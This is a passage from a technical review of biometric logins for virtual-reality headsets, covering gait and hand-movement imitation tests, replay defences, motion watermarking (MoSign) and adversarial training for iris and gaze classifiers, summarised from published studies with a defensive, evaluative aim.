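The video and dictionary experiments both used a phone against the thigh, which swings with every step. The head moves much less, because the legs, spine and neck absorb part of each jolt and people keep their heads fairly steady to see where they are going. If less of the user's individual style reaches the headset, an imitator has less to copy, which makes the attack easier. But a headset sits in nearly the same place every time, whereas a phone shifts in the pocket, so the maker may be able to set a stricter threshold, which would make the attack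 harder. Only a test on the headset can show which difference matters more.

The percentages from phones should therefore not be applied to headsets. The large gap between ordinary strangers and selected or trained attackers is more likely to appear on headsets too, because strangers resemble the user only by chance, while these attackers are chosen or trained for their resemblance.

Resistance to mimicry may depend even more on the design. *SyncGait* (2025) describes a system in which a delivery drone and its customer authenticate each other while the customer walks towards the drone carrying a phone. The system uses the natural swing of the customer's arm. Its accuracy averaged 99.84% across 14 outdoor datasets, and it reportedly resists mimicry. A headset's own sensors don't measure arm swing, so a headset maker can't claim the same protection. The system also performed slightly worse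 on one of three phones, possibly because that phone had an older motion sensor, which is a reason to test every headset model that will offer the login.

### Replaying a recorded walk

An exact recording of the user's gait signal is more dangerous than an imitation because the attacker doesn't have to walk like the user. In Abdrabou and colleagues' login, a copy of the stored cycle would score a ratio of 0, the best possible. They call a perfect match unrealistic, but their rule accepts it. Since nobody takes exactly the same steps twice, a simple precaution is to reject any sample that is almost identical to an earlier one.

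Kumar and colleagues point out that a replay usually requires write access to part of the authentication system, and that an attacker with that much control has little need to fool it. This argument is fair for a headset that isolates its matcher from apps, but weaker for a research prototype that doesn't.

Pistis, a 2022 proposal for gait logins on wearable devices, uses vibration as a liveness check against replays. Vibration can serve as a challenge, like randomly placed dots in a gaze login. If the device vibrates at unpredictable moments during the walk, its motion sensor should record the vibration along with the steps, and an old recording will lack it. A headset would need its own vibration motor, and many have one only in the controllers. The check also doesn't stop an imitator, whose body responds to the vibration like anyone else's.

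A headset's cameras track its position in the room, which a phone in a pocket can't do. Software could therefore also compare the steps in the motion signal with the distance the headset has travelled. A signal that contains five steps is suspect if the headset hasn't moved. No published test appears to have measured how well this check works against replays.

### Why gait is hard to keep secret

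A user's walk can identify them even when an avatar hides their appearance. *De-anonymization Attacks on Metaverse*, by Meng, Zhan and colleagues, presents AvatarHunter, a system that recognises people from videos of their avatars. The researchers recorded ten volunteers, each using ten avatars, in the popular social app VRChat on a Meta Quest 2. Observers with invisible avatars joined the same virtual space and filmed from several sides, which required no permission from the volunteers.

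AvatarHunter identified the right person in 92.1% of trials when the observers had already filmed the avatar (the closed-world setting), and in 66.9% when the avatar was new (the open-world setting). Even in the open-world trials, the person was one of the ten whom the observers had filmed and named beforehand. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so even 66.9% is a serious loss of privacy, but the trials did not test whether the system could detect a stranger.

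AvatarHunter identifies a user, but logging in as that user requires a fresh motion signal that is close enough to their template. An attacker would need to have the user's headset, obtain the user's motion in enough detail, produce a matching signal by walking or injecting data, and pass the threshold and any liveness check. The avatar video may not contain enough detail, because a Quest 2 tracks the head and hand controllers but not the legs, so software has to generate most of an avatar's leg movement.

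A login also has an advantage over an observer like AvatarHunter, which has to use whatever its target happens to do. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) points out that someone who wants to be authenticated will cooperate, so the designer can ask for a particular action. A gait login could ask for a short walk in a straight line.

A headset's camera can also reveal how other people in the room walk. In *GaitGuard*, Romero, Markopoulou and colleagues (2023) filmed 20 people with a HoloLens camera and identified them from the timing of their steps with 68% accuracy, or 78% when they added step length. These figures rose to 88% and 92% respectively when they balanced the amount of data per person by repeating samples from people who had fewer. The higher figures are too optimistic if copies of the same sample were in both the training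 and the test data.

Their defence, GaitGuard, obscures parts of the body in the video before other users receive it. It reduced identification by up to 68% while still delivering 29 frames per second. GaitGuard protects people whom a headset films during a shared session, but not a headset's owner whom a visitor films with a phone. The attackers in Abdrabou and colleagues' experiment needed only video to study.

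### What a sound gait test needs

A good test uses three kinds of human attacker: strangers who walk normally, imitators who have studied video of the target, and imitators who train over several days with feedback on their gait signal. Some of them should be people whose recorded walks already resemble the target's. Each attacker has to wear the headset and walk, since a match in software doesn't show that the person can repeat the walk during a login attempt. The report should give the results for each user.

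Genuine users need to return on several days, refit the headset each time, and walk in different shoes, on different surfaces and with different loads. Kumar and colleagues list footwear, walking surfaces and backpacks among the main obstacles to using gait commercially. Abdrabou and colleagues report that a 5-kilogram bag had little effect, but the ten people who carried one had also enrolled a second profile with the bag, which makes the task easier. In a fair test, people enrol once and the conditions change afterwards. If the maker loosens the threshold to cope with new shoes, the attackers have to try again at that setting.

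Space may be the hardest requirement to meet. Kumar and colleagues' users walked in a corridor about 100 metres long. Five steps are enough for GaitLock, but at 70 centimetres each they take 3.5 metres, and a play area two metres across allows fewer than three steps before a turn. Many people use a headset sitting down or move through virtual worlds with a thumbstick, and some can't walk at all. The test should include small rooms and count every login in which the owner can't take enough steps as a false rejection. If the maker responds by accepting a shorter walk, the imitators should attack that version too, because the matcher has fewer steps to tell people apart by.

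## Testing recognition by head, hand and controller movement

A gait login needs room to walk, but recognition by head and hand movement also works for someone sitting down, because it uses movements the wearer already makes in a headset, such as picking up a virtual object or choosing letters on a floating keyboard. Bystanders can watch and film these movements as easily as a walk, so the login's security depends on details that an observer can't see or can't reproduce.

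### Visible traits and fine movements

The login that Jeon and colleagues built is an example of what such software measures. The headset and its two controllers record their position, rotation and speed 100 times a second, along with the pressure on the buttons. From each recording, the software calculates 224 numbers, most of them summaries such as an average or a maximum over the whole task. Forty describe the height of each device above the floor, the distances between the devices and how far the hands are from the body. Another 180 describe rotation, speed and turning speed. Three give the total distance each device travelled, and one gives how long the user held down the buttons. The team dropped the three distances, which didn't improve accuracy, leaving 221 numbers.

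An onlooker can see the user's height, stance and reach, and the path the hands take. An imitator can copy the stance and the path, and one of similar build already roughly matches the height and reach. It is much harder to copy how sharply a hand slows before it reaches a target, how far the wrist turns or how long a finger stays on a button. These details last a fraction of a second, barely show on video and come from habits that people hardly notice in themselves.

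Some recognition systems depend heavily on visible traits such as body size and posture. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (Nair, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which using speed instead of position reduced identification accuracy from 89% to 32% on one dataset and from 42% to 13% on another. Position data reveal body size and posture, so the systems probably identified people mostly by those traits.

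Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, found less dependence on height. They identified people from ten seconds of movement in four commercial games, each with 30 players. When they removed each player's average height from the data, the best accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points in three games and by 11 points in the fourth, a shooting game.

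The number of people in a test also matters. Baldoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 55,541 players of the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Fixed traits such as height were enough to tell people apart in small groups, but in large groups the software also needed their patterns of movement. A login test with 20 people may therefore give a low error rate largely because they differ in build, and that result wouldn't hold against an attacker built like the user.

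Software can adjust movement data for a user's height and arm length. Giaretta describes an experiment in which 16 people bowled and shot arrows in virtual reality, and this adjustment improved recognition. A login that uses it should give less of an advantage to an attacker whose build is similar to the user's, but nobody seems to have tested one against imitators.

### A login based on grabbing, pointing and typing

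Jeon and colleagues asked 24 people to do three tasks with a Meta Quest Pro. In the grabbing task, participants reached for 13 virtual balls that appeared one at a time around a circle half a metre in front of them, always in the same order. In the pointing task, they aimed a virtual ray from the controller at 13 balls two or four metres away. In the typing task, they used the ray to pick letters on a keyboard 3.75 metres away, with a different sentence each time. Everyone did the tasks in two sessions 30 minutes apart and a third at least three days later, and took the headset off between sessions.

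A real headset has no recordings of its future attackers, so the team set aside four participants of different heights and trained the software to distinguish each user's samples from theirs. The other 19 participants, whose data the software had never processed, served as the strangers in the test.

| The user's data for training | Grabbing | Pointing | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 3.9% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
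| Two sessions | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Two sessions plus artificial samples | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

*Median equal error rates (EER) across users.*

The paper's headline figures are in the bottom row. Software calculated the artificial samples as points between the user's real samples. Someone who enrols in a single sitting, as headset users normally do, should expect error rates closer to the top row.

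Even the bottom row describes only a typical user. For typing, the middle half of users' EERs spanned 5.3 percentage points. Since an EER can't be below zero, about a quarter of users must have had one of 5.3% or more. Each user supplied only 20 typing samples in the last session, so a single rejected sample adds 5 percentage points to that user's rejection rate. The median of 0.3% means that the typical user's scores hardly overlapped with those of strangers, but it isn't a precise estimate of how often either error would occur.

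### What happened when people imitated the user

For the attack test, Jeon and colleagues chose a man and a woman as victims and four other participants as attackers. For each victim, two of the attackers were within 5 centimetres of the victim's height, and the other two differed by at least 10 centimetres. Attackers shorter than their victim stood on a footstool.

The attackers first tried to log in knowing only the victim's height. They then watched from close by as the victim did each task four times, and tried again. Before the last round, they studied video from the front, side and back for 30 to 60 minutes. Each attacker made ten attempts per task against each victim in each round, so each attack rate in the table is based on 80 attempts.

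| Task | Median EER with strangers | Attacker knew only the height | Attacker had watched four times | Attacker had studied video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 0.4% | 3.8% (3) | 16.3% (13) | 23.8% (19) |
| Pointing | 2.6% | 1.3% (1) | 0% | 1.3% (1) |
| Typing | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% (1) | 0% |

*The number of successful attempts is in brackets. The paper's discussion places the one typing success in the video round, but its results and totals place it in the round before.*

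Attackers who had studied the video got in 19 times by grabbing and only once by pointing. Grabbing had the lower EER, so a maker who compared only EERs would still choose it over pointing.

An EER is measured on people who do the task in their own way, so it doesn't show how well they could imitate the user if they tried. Suppose a login measured only how high people hold their hands, and 20 test participants all held them at different heights. The login would tell them apart perfectly, with an EER of zero, but anyone who had seen the user could get in by holding their hands at the same height.

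Grabbing may be easier to imitate because people's grabbing movements differ in ways an onlooker can see and copy. This seems more likely than Jeon and colleagues' suggestion that the movements are fairly alike, which is hard to reconcile with the low EER, since the software could distinguish people by how they grab. The balls were within arm's reach and always appeared in the same order, so the whole movement was in plain view. Pointing and typing depend on small turns of the wrist. At the distance of the keyboard, a one-degree turn moves the ray by about 6.5 centimetres, while the hand hardly seems to move. Users also typed a new sentence each time, so the attackers had no fixed sequence to rehearse.

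The experiment didn't test this explanation, and one result complicates it. When the team removed the measurements of rotation and speed, the EER for grabbing rose from 0.8% to 6.3%, so the login didn't rely only on height and reach. However, the removed measurements include the average angle of each controller, which an observer can see at least roughly.

### How much weight the attack rates can bear

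The 23.8% success rate comes from only two victims and four attackers, so the rate for other users could be very different. Most of the successful attempts after watching the victim came from attackers of similar height. If all 19 successes in the video round also came from them, those attackers succeeded in 19 of their 40 attempts, or 48%. An attacker who can choose a victim of the same height may therefore succeed much more often than 23.8% of the time.

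Practice or chance could account for the rise from 16.3% to 23.8%, so it doesn't show how much the video helped. Every attacker went through the rounds in the same order, so by the last round they had already tried each task 20 times against each victim. The rise from 3.8% to 16.3% is larger, but practice could account for it too.

The results for pointing and typing are encouraging but don't prove these tasks are safe. Even if all 80 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%. Jeon and colleagues also don't report the threshold they used in the attack test, or how often it rejected the two victims. A very strict threshold would keep imitators out but might also reject the real user.

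The attackers had some advantages over an ordinary visitor, because they came from the original group and had already done the tasks in three sessions. But they didn't train for days with feedback on their signal, as the imitator in the treadmill gait experiment did. A patient attacker might do better, especially at grabbing.

These results matter for product design because grabbing is otherwise attractive, with a very low EER and 87.5% of participants finding it easy. The same share found pointing easy, but only 25% found typing easy. On this evidence, pointing is the best compromise. Jeon and colleagues suggest making grabbing more secure by placing the objects at random, so that attackers can't rehearse the sequence. Attackers could still copy the user's stance and reach, so a maker would need to repeat the imitation test.

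### Earlier tests with real attackers

*BioMove* (Olade, Fleming and Liang, 2020) tested imitation attacks on a system that recognised people by their head, hand and eye movements as they moved virtual balls and cubes into containers. Twelve attackers watched videos of two users and then did the same tasks. Six of the attackers resembled the users in height, arm span and weight. Jeon and colleagues call their own experiment the "first empirical evaluation with real attackers in VR authentication", but this is not literally true because *BioMove* came earlier.

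The software gave every attacker a confidence below 50%, compared with an average of 98% for genuine users. Attackers who resembled the user scored higher than the others, and higher still if they were of the same sex, which agrees with the later finding about height. But Olade and colleagues proposed a threshold of 80% only after seeing the attackers' scores, and their main system chose the most likely person from a group of 15. They also designed a version that could reject outsiders, but tested it on other participants' ordinary movements and not on the imitators. The experiment is good evidence that imitation was difficult for this task, but it doesn't measure how often a finished login system would accept an attacker.

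Giaretta's 2022 survey describes two further tests. Headbanger, a login for the Google Glass smart glasses, recognises how people move their heads to fast music. Its EER was 4.43% with ten seconds of music, and fewer than 3% of imitation attempts succeeded. Imitators apparently did no better than strangers, unless the imitation test used a stricter threshold. Google Glass isn't a virtual reality headset, so this test doesn't contradict the claim. The second test does, because RubikAuth is a virtual reality login, in which the user enters a code on a coloured cube. Attackers who had observed or filmed users succeeded in 8 of 540 attempts. However, they had to discover the code and didn't need to move like the user.

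*Using External Video to Attack Behavior-Based Security Mechanisms in Virtual Reality (VR)* (Miller, Banerjee and Banerjee, 2022) also studies attacks on a movement login, the ball-throwing one described earlier, but does not have an attacker imitate the throw.

Jeon and colleagues add a comparison of attackers' success rates by task and by what the attacker had seen, against a login trained on earlier sessions. This showed the weakness of grabbing, which an average over the three tasks would have partly hidden. Across all tasks, only 8.3% of attempts in the video round succeeded.

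### Why recognition weakens over time

People's movements change from one day to the next. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, using recordings of 183 people who met in virtual reality for eight weekly sessions of group discussions and building activities. The recognition software used only speed and acceleration, so the results depend on how people moved and not directly on their height.

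The team trained the software on one week's session, tested it on another, and measured how often it ranked the right person above another person chosen at random. Guessing would score 50%. The estimated score was 86.3% when the sessions were a week apart and 74.4% when they were seven weeks apart.

Much of the loss occurs as soon as a session ends. In another comparison, Miller and colleagues tested whether software could identify a person among all 183 from about five minutes of movement. It succeeded 71.7% of the time when trained on other parts of the same session, and 49.2% of the time when trained only on data from earlier weeks. A test that enrols people and attacks their accounts on the same afternoon will therefore make the login look more reliable than it is.

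Accuracy also fell over time in other experiments. Baldoni and colleagues describe one with 15 people over eight weeks, in which a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications worsened by 38% between the first and fourth sessions. In a study that Miller and colleagues review, delays of a few days made no difference, but accuracy was lower after 7 to 18 months.

A login that includes height and reach may keep working for longer, because adults' bodies change little in a few months. But it would rely on the traits that a lookalike shares.

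These experiments measured identification, not login, but the same drift lowers the user's login scores. In the invented scores from the first section, a threshold of 70 rejected the real user in two out of ten attempts and admitted no strangers. If all the user's scores drop by 8 points over two months, the same threshold rejects four out of ten. The maker can restore the old rejection rate by lowering the threshold to 63, but one stranger in ten would then get in, as would any imitator who scores between 63 and 69. The lower threshold helps imitators more than most strangers because studying the user tends to produce scores just short of the original threshold.

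Better enrolment is a safer remedy than a looser threshold. Adding a second session of training data cut the median EER for grabbing from 3.9% to 0.6%. Miller and colleagues found that short recordings from several sessions identified people better than long recordings from fewer sessions. Updating the template over time also helps, as long as a successful imitation can't become part of it. Whatever the maker chooses, the tester should repeat the imitation attempts weeks after enrolment, at the threshold then in use, and report how often the system rejects the victims' own login attempts.

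### One application's template in another

Changing the activity reduces accuracy more than waiting a few weeks does. Each participant in Baldoni and colleagues' data played two games. The best software identified 79% to almost 100% of samples correctly when it trained on the first eight minutes of a game and was tested on the next two. When it trained on one game and was tested on the other, accuracy never exceeded 30%. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so some identifying information carries over between games, but far too little for a login.

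Recognition methods also transfer poorly between tasks. Jeon and colleagues tested a method that other researchers had designed for ball-throwing, where its published EERs were below 10%. On the grabbing, pointing and typing data, its EER was 32% to 39%, even with two sessions of training.

A maker could respond by setting a threshold loose enough to accept the user in any application, but that would also admit many strangers and imitators. Separate templates for each application would allow stricter thresholds, but an attacker could then choose the application whose movements are easiest to copy, so security depends on the attacker's success rate in that application. The simplest solution is to ask for the same short task at every login. This gives up the convenience of recognising people during ordinary use, but it lets the maker choose a task that is hard to imitate.

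Baldoni and colleagues write that subtle movement patterns are extremely hard for other people to mimic, but they didn't test this with imitators. The grabbing results show that we can't assume such patterns are hard to mimic in every activity.

### Who else has the user's movements

As with gait, a recording of the user's sensor data is more dangerous than an imitation if the attacker can get it into the system. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 papers on motion privacy in XR, 100 of them published since August 2022. It distinguishes three groups who can obtain a user's movements without breaking into anything. The first is the headset's maker, which receives the data directly from the sensors. The second is apps, which receive the data while they run, and other users, who can estimate it from the avatar they see. The third is anyone with access to stored recordings,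 who can analyse them later.

Some of those recordings are public. Nair and colleagues used a collection of 4.7 million game recordings from 105,852 people. They tried to hide the identities of the 500 people with the most recordings by adding random errors with a standard deviation of two metres, reducing the recordings to one frame per second, rounding every position to the nearest metre, or keeping only a single number describing the rotation of the left hand. Given enough recordings of each person, the software still identified all 500 in every case.

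This result is serious for privacy, but it doesn't show that such poor data would open a headset. Identification can combine weak clues from many recordings, while a login compares one fresh sample with a template. Jeon and colleagues' login takes measurements 100 times a second, so a recording at one frame per second lacks most of the detail it uses. A full-quality recording of the right task is a greater danger, so an assessor should find out which apps can obtain one.

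Software can also protect users by altering their movement data before other people receive it. A movement login should then work inside the headset, on the original data. A remote service that receives only the altered data can no longer recognise the user by movement.

### Synthetic movement data

Recruiting hundreds of people for a headset experiment is expensive, so researchers have begun to create artificial participants. Wang and McMahan (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, created 100 by blending the recorded movements of pairs of real people who had assembled toy structures in virtual reality. Each artificial participant's movements were halfway between those of the two real people.

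Recognition software handled the artificial movers much like additional people. When 100 of them were added to 100 real participants, the share of samples it identified correctly fell from 93% to 91% in one assembly task and from 94% to 89% in another. It mistook an artificial mover for one of the two people it was based on in 1.5% to 6.9% of cases.

Such data could help developers check whether a login still works with more users, but it can't replace real strangers in a security test. Blending two people never produces someone taller than the taller one, so it adds no unusual builds. All the information comes from the same 100 people, so a confidence interval calculated as if there were 200 would be too narrow. The training and test data also came from the same recordings, so the accuracy doesn't show whether Wang and McMahan's artificial movers would remain distinct on another day.

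The low rate of confusion also doesn't show that a login would reject synthetic movement. The software had learned to identify each artificial mover as a separate person, so it could give that answer. A login is set up to recognise only its own user and has to accept or reject each sample. Wang and McMahan didn't test whether a login would reject the artificial movers, which weren't meant to impersonate anyone.

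### MoSign: a secret carried in the motion

If many people can observe and record a user's movements, a service needs some other way to tell that the movements it receives are current and come from the right source. Che, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *MoSign*, present a way to do this for people whose avatars move anonymously in social virtual reality. It works like this:

1. The user and a service they trust share a secret key in advance.
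2. At the start of a session, the service sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The user's software combines the key, the challenge and the current ten-second period into a code, and hides the code in slight changes to the avatar's style of movement.
4. The service calculates the code it expects and compares it with the one it reads from the motion.

The code has 63 bits, and a single reading passes only if at least 47 match. Someone without the key would match about half of them by luck, and the probability of matching 47 or more is about 6 in 100,000. The service also accepts the codes for the periods just before and after, to allow for differences between clocks, which raises the probability of passing by luck to about 18 in 100,000.

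When Che and colleagues replayed recorded motion in answer to a new challenge, the service accepted 1 of 10,056 attempts. An attacker who could submit 64 candidates succeeded 1.7% of the time, so a service has to limit tries. Every replay succeeded in a version with a mark that never changed.

A correct answer to a session's challenge proves that whoever controls the motion stream has the secret key and used it for that challenge. A movement match shows only that two samples are alike, and an imitator's sample or an old recording can also resemble the user's. A key also lets the service recognise a returning key holder without learning who they are. Users can replace a stolen key, but they can't replace their way of moving.

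However, the mark doesn't show whose body is moving. If a visitor puts on an unlocked headset that holds the key, the software will mark the visitor's movements just as it marks the owner's. MoSign therefore still needs a login that recognises the wearer, or at least a passcode, to control who can use the key.

The protection against replay also has a gap, because a response up to 20 seconds old can still pass. The service accepted all 256 recordings that arrived one period late in the same session and rejected all those that arrived two periods late. The system does not claim to stop an attacker who relays the user's movements in real time.

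MoSign isn't ready for ordinary conversation in virtual reality either. The software has to collect 9.8 seconds of movement before it can send any, although a version with a two-second delay was almost as accurate. Che and colleagues tested MoSign on existing motion recordings and haven't yet studied whether people notice the changes to the avatar's movements. Before relying on it, a service would have to test it with people in headsets, including attempts to use the key after the headset has passed to someone else.

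## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered in a calculated way to mislead a classifier. To pass a biometric login, it only has to fall on the accepted side of the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the classifier accepts from those it rejects. It does not have to resemble the user, whereas a mimic has to move like the user and a printed iris has to carry the user's pattern.

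A login that checks for fakes has two decision boundaries, one in the spoof detector and one in the biometric matcher, and an attacker may have to cross both with one sample.

Random noise rarely changes a spoofing detector's decision. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel becomes one brightness level lighter or darker at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. If every pixel changes by one level in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 100. A person would probably see no difference between the two altered images. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many small, coordinated changes can add up in much the same way.

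### Altered files, physical patterns and calculated movements

An attacker who can alter data inside the device controls every number the classifier receives. This is an injection attack, so the altered data doesn't have to pass through the headset's optics. Narkar and David-John did this with eye images altered to include another person's iris.

An attacker can use a pattern on a physical object without access to the software, but the pattern must still work after it has been printed or displayed, lit and captured by a camera. In *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters*, Ogino, Kakizaki and colleagues (2024) measured how much these steps weaken an attack. They altered iris images so that a conventional matcher would match them to another person. The most effective images matched in 97.5% of cases when tested as files. When the team showed them to laboratory cameras on paper or on an electronic-paper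 display, between 30% and 86% matched, depending on the medium and the camera.

Movement logins add a different obstacle, because a person may have to perform the calculated input. *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2024) studied a login based on ten computer mouse movements. The attacker has full access to the login software and calculates one movement that would help them pass, but must then make it by hand. The study simulated human inaccuracy by adding random errors to the calculated movement. On a headset, the attacker would have to control their head and both hands at once, which is probably harder, but nobody seems to have tested this.

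The enclosed optics of a headset should make physical adversarial patterns harder to use. *Rapidly deploying on-device eye tracking by distilling visual foundation models* (2026) describes extreme camera angles and strong reflections, which would stretch a pattern calculated for a flat, frontal image, hide parts of it and add bright spots. However, a headset also shuts out most room light and keeps the camera at a nearly fixed distance, so an attacker who buys the same headset can practise under almost the same conditions as the real attempt. No published experiment appears to have measured which effect is larger.

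### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training shows the classifier altered samples with their correct labels, so that it learns to classify them properly. Madry and colleagues set out the usual formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), whose approach Ogino and colleagues adopt:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

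- n is the number of training samples, i numbers them from 1 to n, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- xᵢ is one sample, such as an eye image, and yᵢ is its correct label, such as "live" or "fake".
- δᵢ is the alteration to that sample, ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest size allowed.
- θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, and f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) is its answer for the altered sample.
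- L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from the correct label.

The "max" part represents an attacker who chooses the most damaging permitted alteration to each sample. The "min" part represents the defender, who adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of this worst-case damage. When ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

Two assumptions in the formula limit what adversarial training can guarantee. The formula assumes that an attacker's changes to the input stay within ε, by the chosen measure of size, but a real attacker may not keep to that limit. It also assumes an exact maximum, which software can usually only approximate. If the software searches badly, the classifier learns to resist only weak attacks.

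### A detector with one measurement

The effect is easiest to follow in a detector that takes a single measurement from each eye image, on a scale from 0 to 100, and accepts the image as live if the result reaches a threshold. Suppose the developers have these twenty invented measurements:

- Fakes: 12, 18, 23, 27, 33, 36, 42, 45, 47, 48
- Live eyes: 52, 57, 64, 68, 73, 78, 82, 87, 91, 96

A threshold of 50 sorts all twenty correctly, but an attacker who can raise a fake's measurement by up to 10 gets the last four fakes through. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the attacker alters only fakes, the average worst-case loss at this threshold is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. Adversarial training would move the threshold to a value with a lower worst-case loss, such as 60. None of the altered fakes reaches 60, but the live eyes that measured 52 and 57 now fail, so the average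 loss is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10.

| Threshold | Unaltered fakes accepted | Fakes accepted when raised by up to 10 | Fakes accepted when raised by up to 15 | Live eyes rejected | Accuracy on unaltered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (ordinary training) | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| 60 (adversarial training, ε = 10) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 90% |

The training has moved the boundary away from the fakes, so the system now rejects live users who were close to it. It gives full protection only up to the attack strength that the developers assumed, and an attacker who can add 15 still gets three fakes through. A measurement that separates live users from fakes more widely allows the same robustness with less loss of accuracy. If the lowest live measurement had been 65, for example, the threshold could have moved to 60 without rejecting any live users.

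A neural network has millions of parameters, and training can bend its decision boundary as well as move it. The network may also learn to rely on different image features. The loss of ordinary accuracy can therefore be smaller or larger than in this example, and developers have to measure it.

### An iris detector attacked through a camera

Ogino and colleagues ran the most useful of these experiments for an iris login, because their altered images had to pass through a camera and they tested a matcher as well as a detector. They assumed a strong attacker with an image of the target's iris, a copy of the detector and a camera to practise with. They compared a detector trained on ordinary fakes with one also trained on fakes carrying a calculated pattern. They then calculated new patterns against each detector, so the second one faced attacks designed to fool it, not just old ones.

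| Measure | Trained on ordinary fakes | Also trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fakes taken for live, first camera | 71.5% | 21.0% |
| Altered fakes taken for live, second camera | 53.5% | 1.0% |
| Altered fakes that passed both detector and matcher, first camera | 58.0% | 19.5% |
| Altered fakes that passed both detector and matcher, second camera | 24.0% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary fakes taken for live | 0.5% | 0% |
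| Genuine images rejected | 0% | 0% |

*The first four rows give the most successful attack in each case.*

The improvement is large, and it held on the second camera, which supplied no training images for the detector. In the worst case, however, the hardened system still accepted about one in five altered fakes, nearly three times the 7% overall limit for Android's strongest class. The matcher used a fairly lenient threshold, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

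The finding of no loss on clean samples is less convincing. The genuine images came from an existing collection, while the team photographed all the fakes with its own cameras. A detector could do well by recognising the source of an image, and it might then reject a live eye photographed with one of the team's cameras. The test also contained only 200 genuine images, so the true rejection rate could still be about 1.5% even though none were rejected.

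The choice of matcher mattered as much as the training. With a neural-network matcher in place of the conventional one, no more than 1% of the altered fakes got through any version of the system. But Ogino and colleagues suggest that this matcher performs poorly on pictures of prints and displays in general, so its resistance may be an accidental result of its training data.

### Gaze data from a headset, motion data from a phone

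Only one of these experiments used headset data, and its classifier used gaze to identify what a person was reading, not who the person was. *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling, 2020) used recordings of 20 people reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook in virtual reality. The attacker knew the classifier and altered the measurements that the software had calculated from the gaze, such as the average length of a fixation, which requires access deep inside the software.

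The attack reduced accuracy from mostly between 80% and 90% to below 33%, the level of guessing, in all but one case. The researchers then retrained the classifier with adversarial examples and calculated new attacks against the retrained version. Accuracy stayed between 40% and 70% under untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, and under some targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. Other targeted attacks still pushed it below 33%. The retraining had included no targeted attacks, so these results also show how the defence performed against a new type of attack. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed.

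Attacks on the retrained classifier needed larger changes to the measurements. One attack that got newspaper reading classified as comic reading changed them by clearly more than the difference between two ordinary recordings. A separate check for implausible values might detect such a change.

Targeted attacks are the relevant threat to a login because an impostor needs the system to give one particular answer. Adversarial training only partly protected against them, and the classifier had only three possible answers. The percentages are weak evidence about gaze logins, but anyone hardening one should train and test it against impersonation rather than against attacks that cause any wrong answer.

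The evidence on motion sensors comes from phones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, Benegui and Ionescu (2020) trained four networks to recognise 50 people by how a phone moved when they tapped its screen. The networks misidentified 4% to 8% of unaltered recordings. When recordings were altered to fool a particular network, that network misidentified at least 99.5% of them. The experiment didn't include adversarial training. The errors also don't show that an attacker could log in as a chosen person, because the network could have named any of the other 49 people.

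The same altered recordings also caused error rates between 5% and 93% on networks they were not designed for, depending mainly on how the researchers had produced them. When all four networks voted, the error rate was 2.45% on unaltered recordings but up to 87% on altered ones. Even if a headset's maker keeps its matcher secret, attackers could therefore practise on one of their own, though with unpredictable success.

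No published test appears to cover adversarial training for a headset login based on the iris, face, gait or hand movement. An assessor who is told that a headset's login is "adversarially trained" should ask for the maker's own test results.

### Adversarial augmentation for unfamiliar datasets

Developers also use adversarial examples to help a detector cope with new cameras and new fakes. Pal, Sony and Ross (2024) tried this with conventional iris images in *A Parametric Approach to Adversarial Augmentation for Cross-Domain Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2025. Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or brightened ones. Pal and colleagues trained a second network to produce copies that look like ordinary rotated or brightened images but that the detector gets wrong. They added 250 to 400 of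 these, both live eyes and fakes, to the original images and retrained the detector.

They did this with three image collections, one at a time, and tested each resulting detector on images from four collections. The table shows the share of attacks missed before and after, with the threshold set so that the detector rejects 0.1% of genuine images.

| Test images | Trained on Clarkson | Trained on IIITD-WVU | Trained on Notre Dame |
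|---|---|---|---|
| Clarkson | 10.9% → 8.9% | 76.3% → 48.5% | 43.2% → 23.5% |
| Warsaw, first camera | 63.7% → 7.6% | 41.8% → 14.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Warsaw, other camera | 59.3% → 11.3% | 2.7% → 10.1% | 5.1% → 12.1% |
| Notre Dame, lenses from three makers | 36.2% → 5.7% | 6.9% → 1.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Notre Dame, lenses from two other makers | 78.6% → 50.1% | 50.1% → 42.7% | 6.2% → 24.4% |
| IIITD-WVU | 55.8% → 48.2% | 54.1% → 32.0% | 13.0% → 24.0% |

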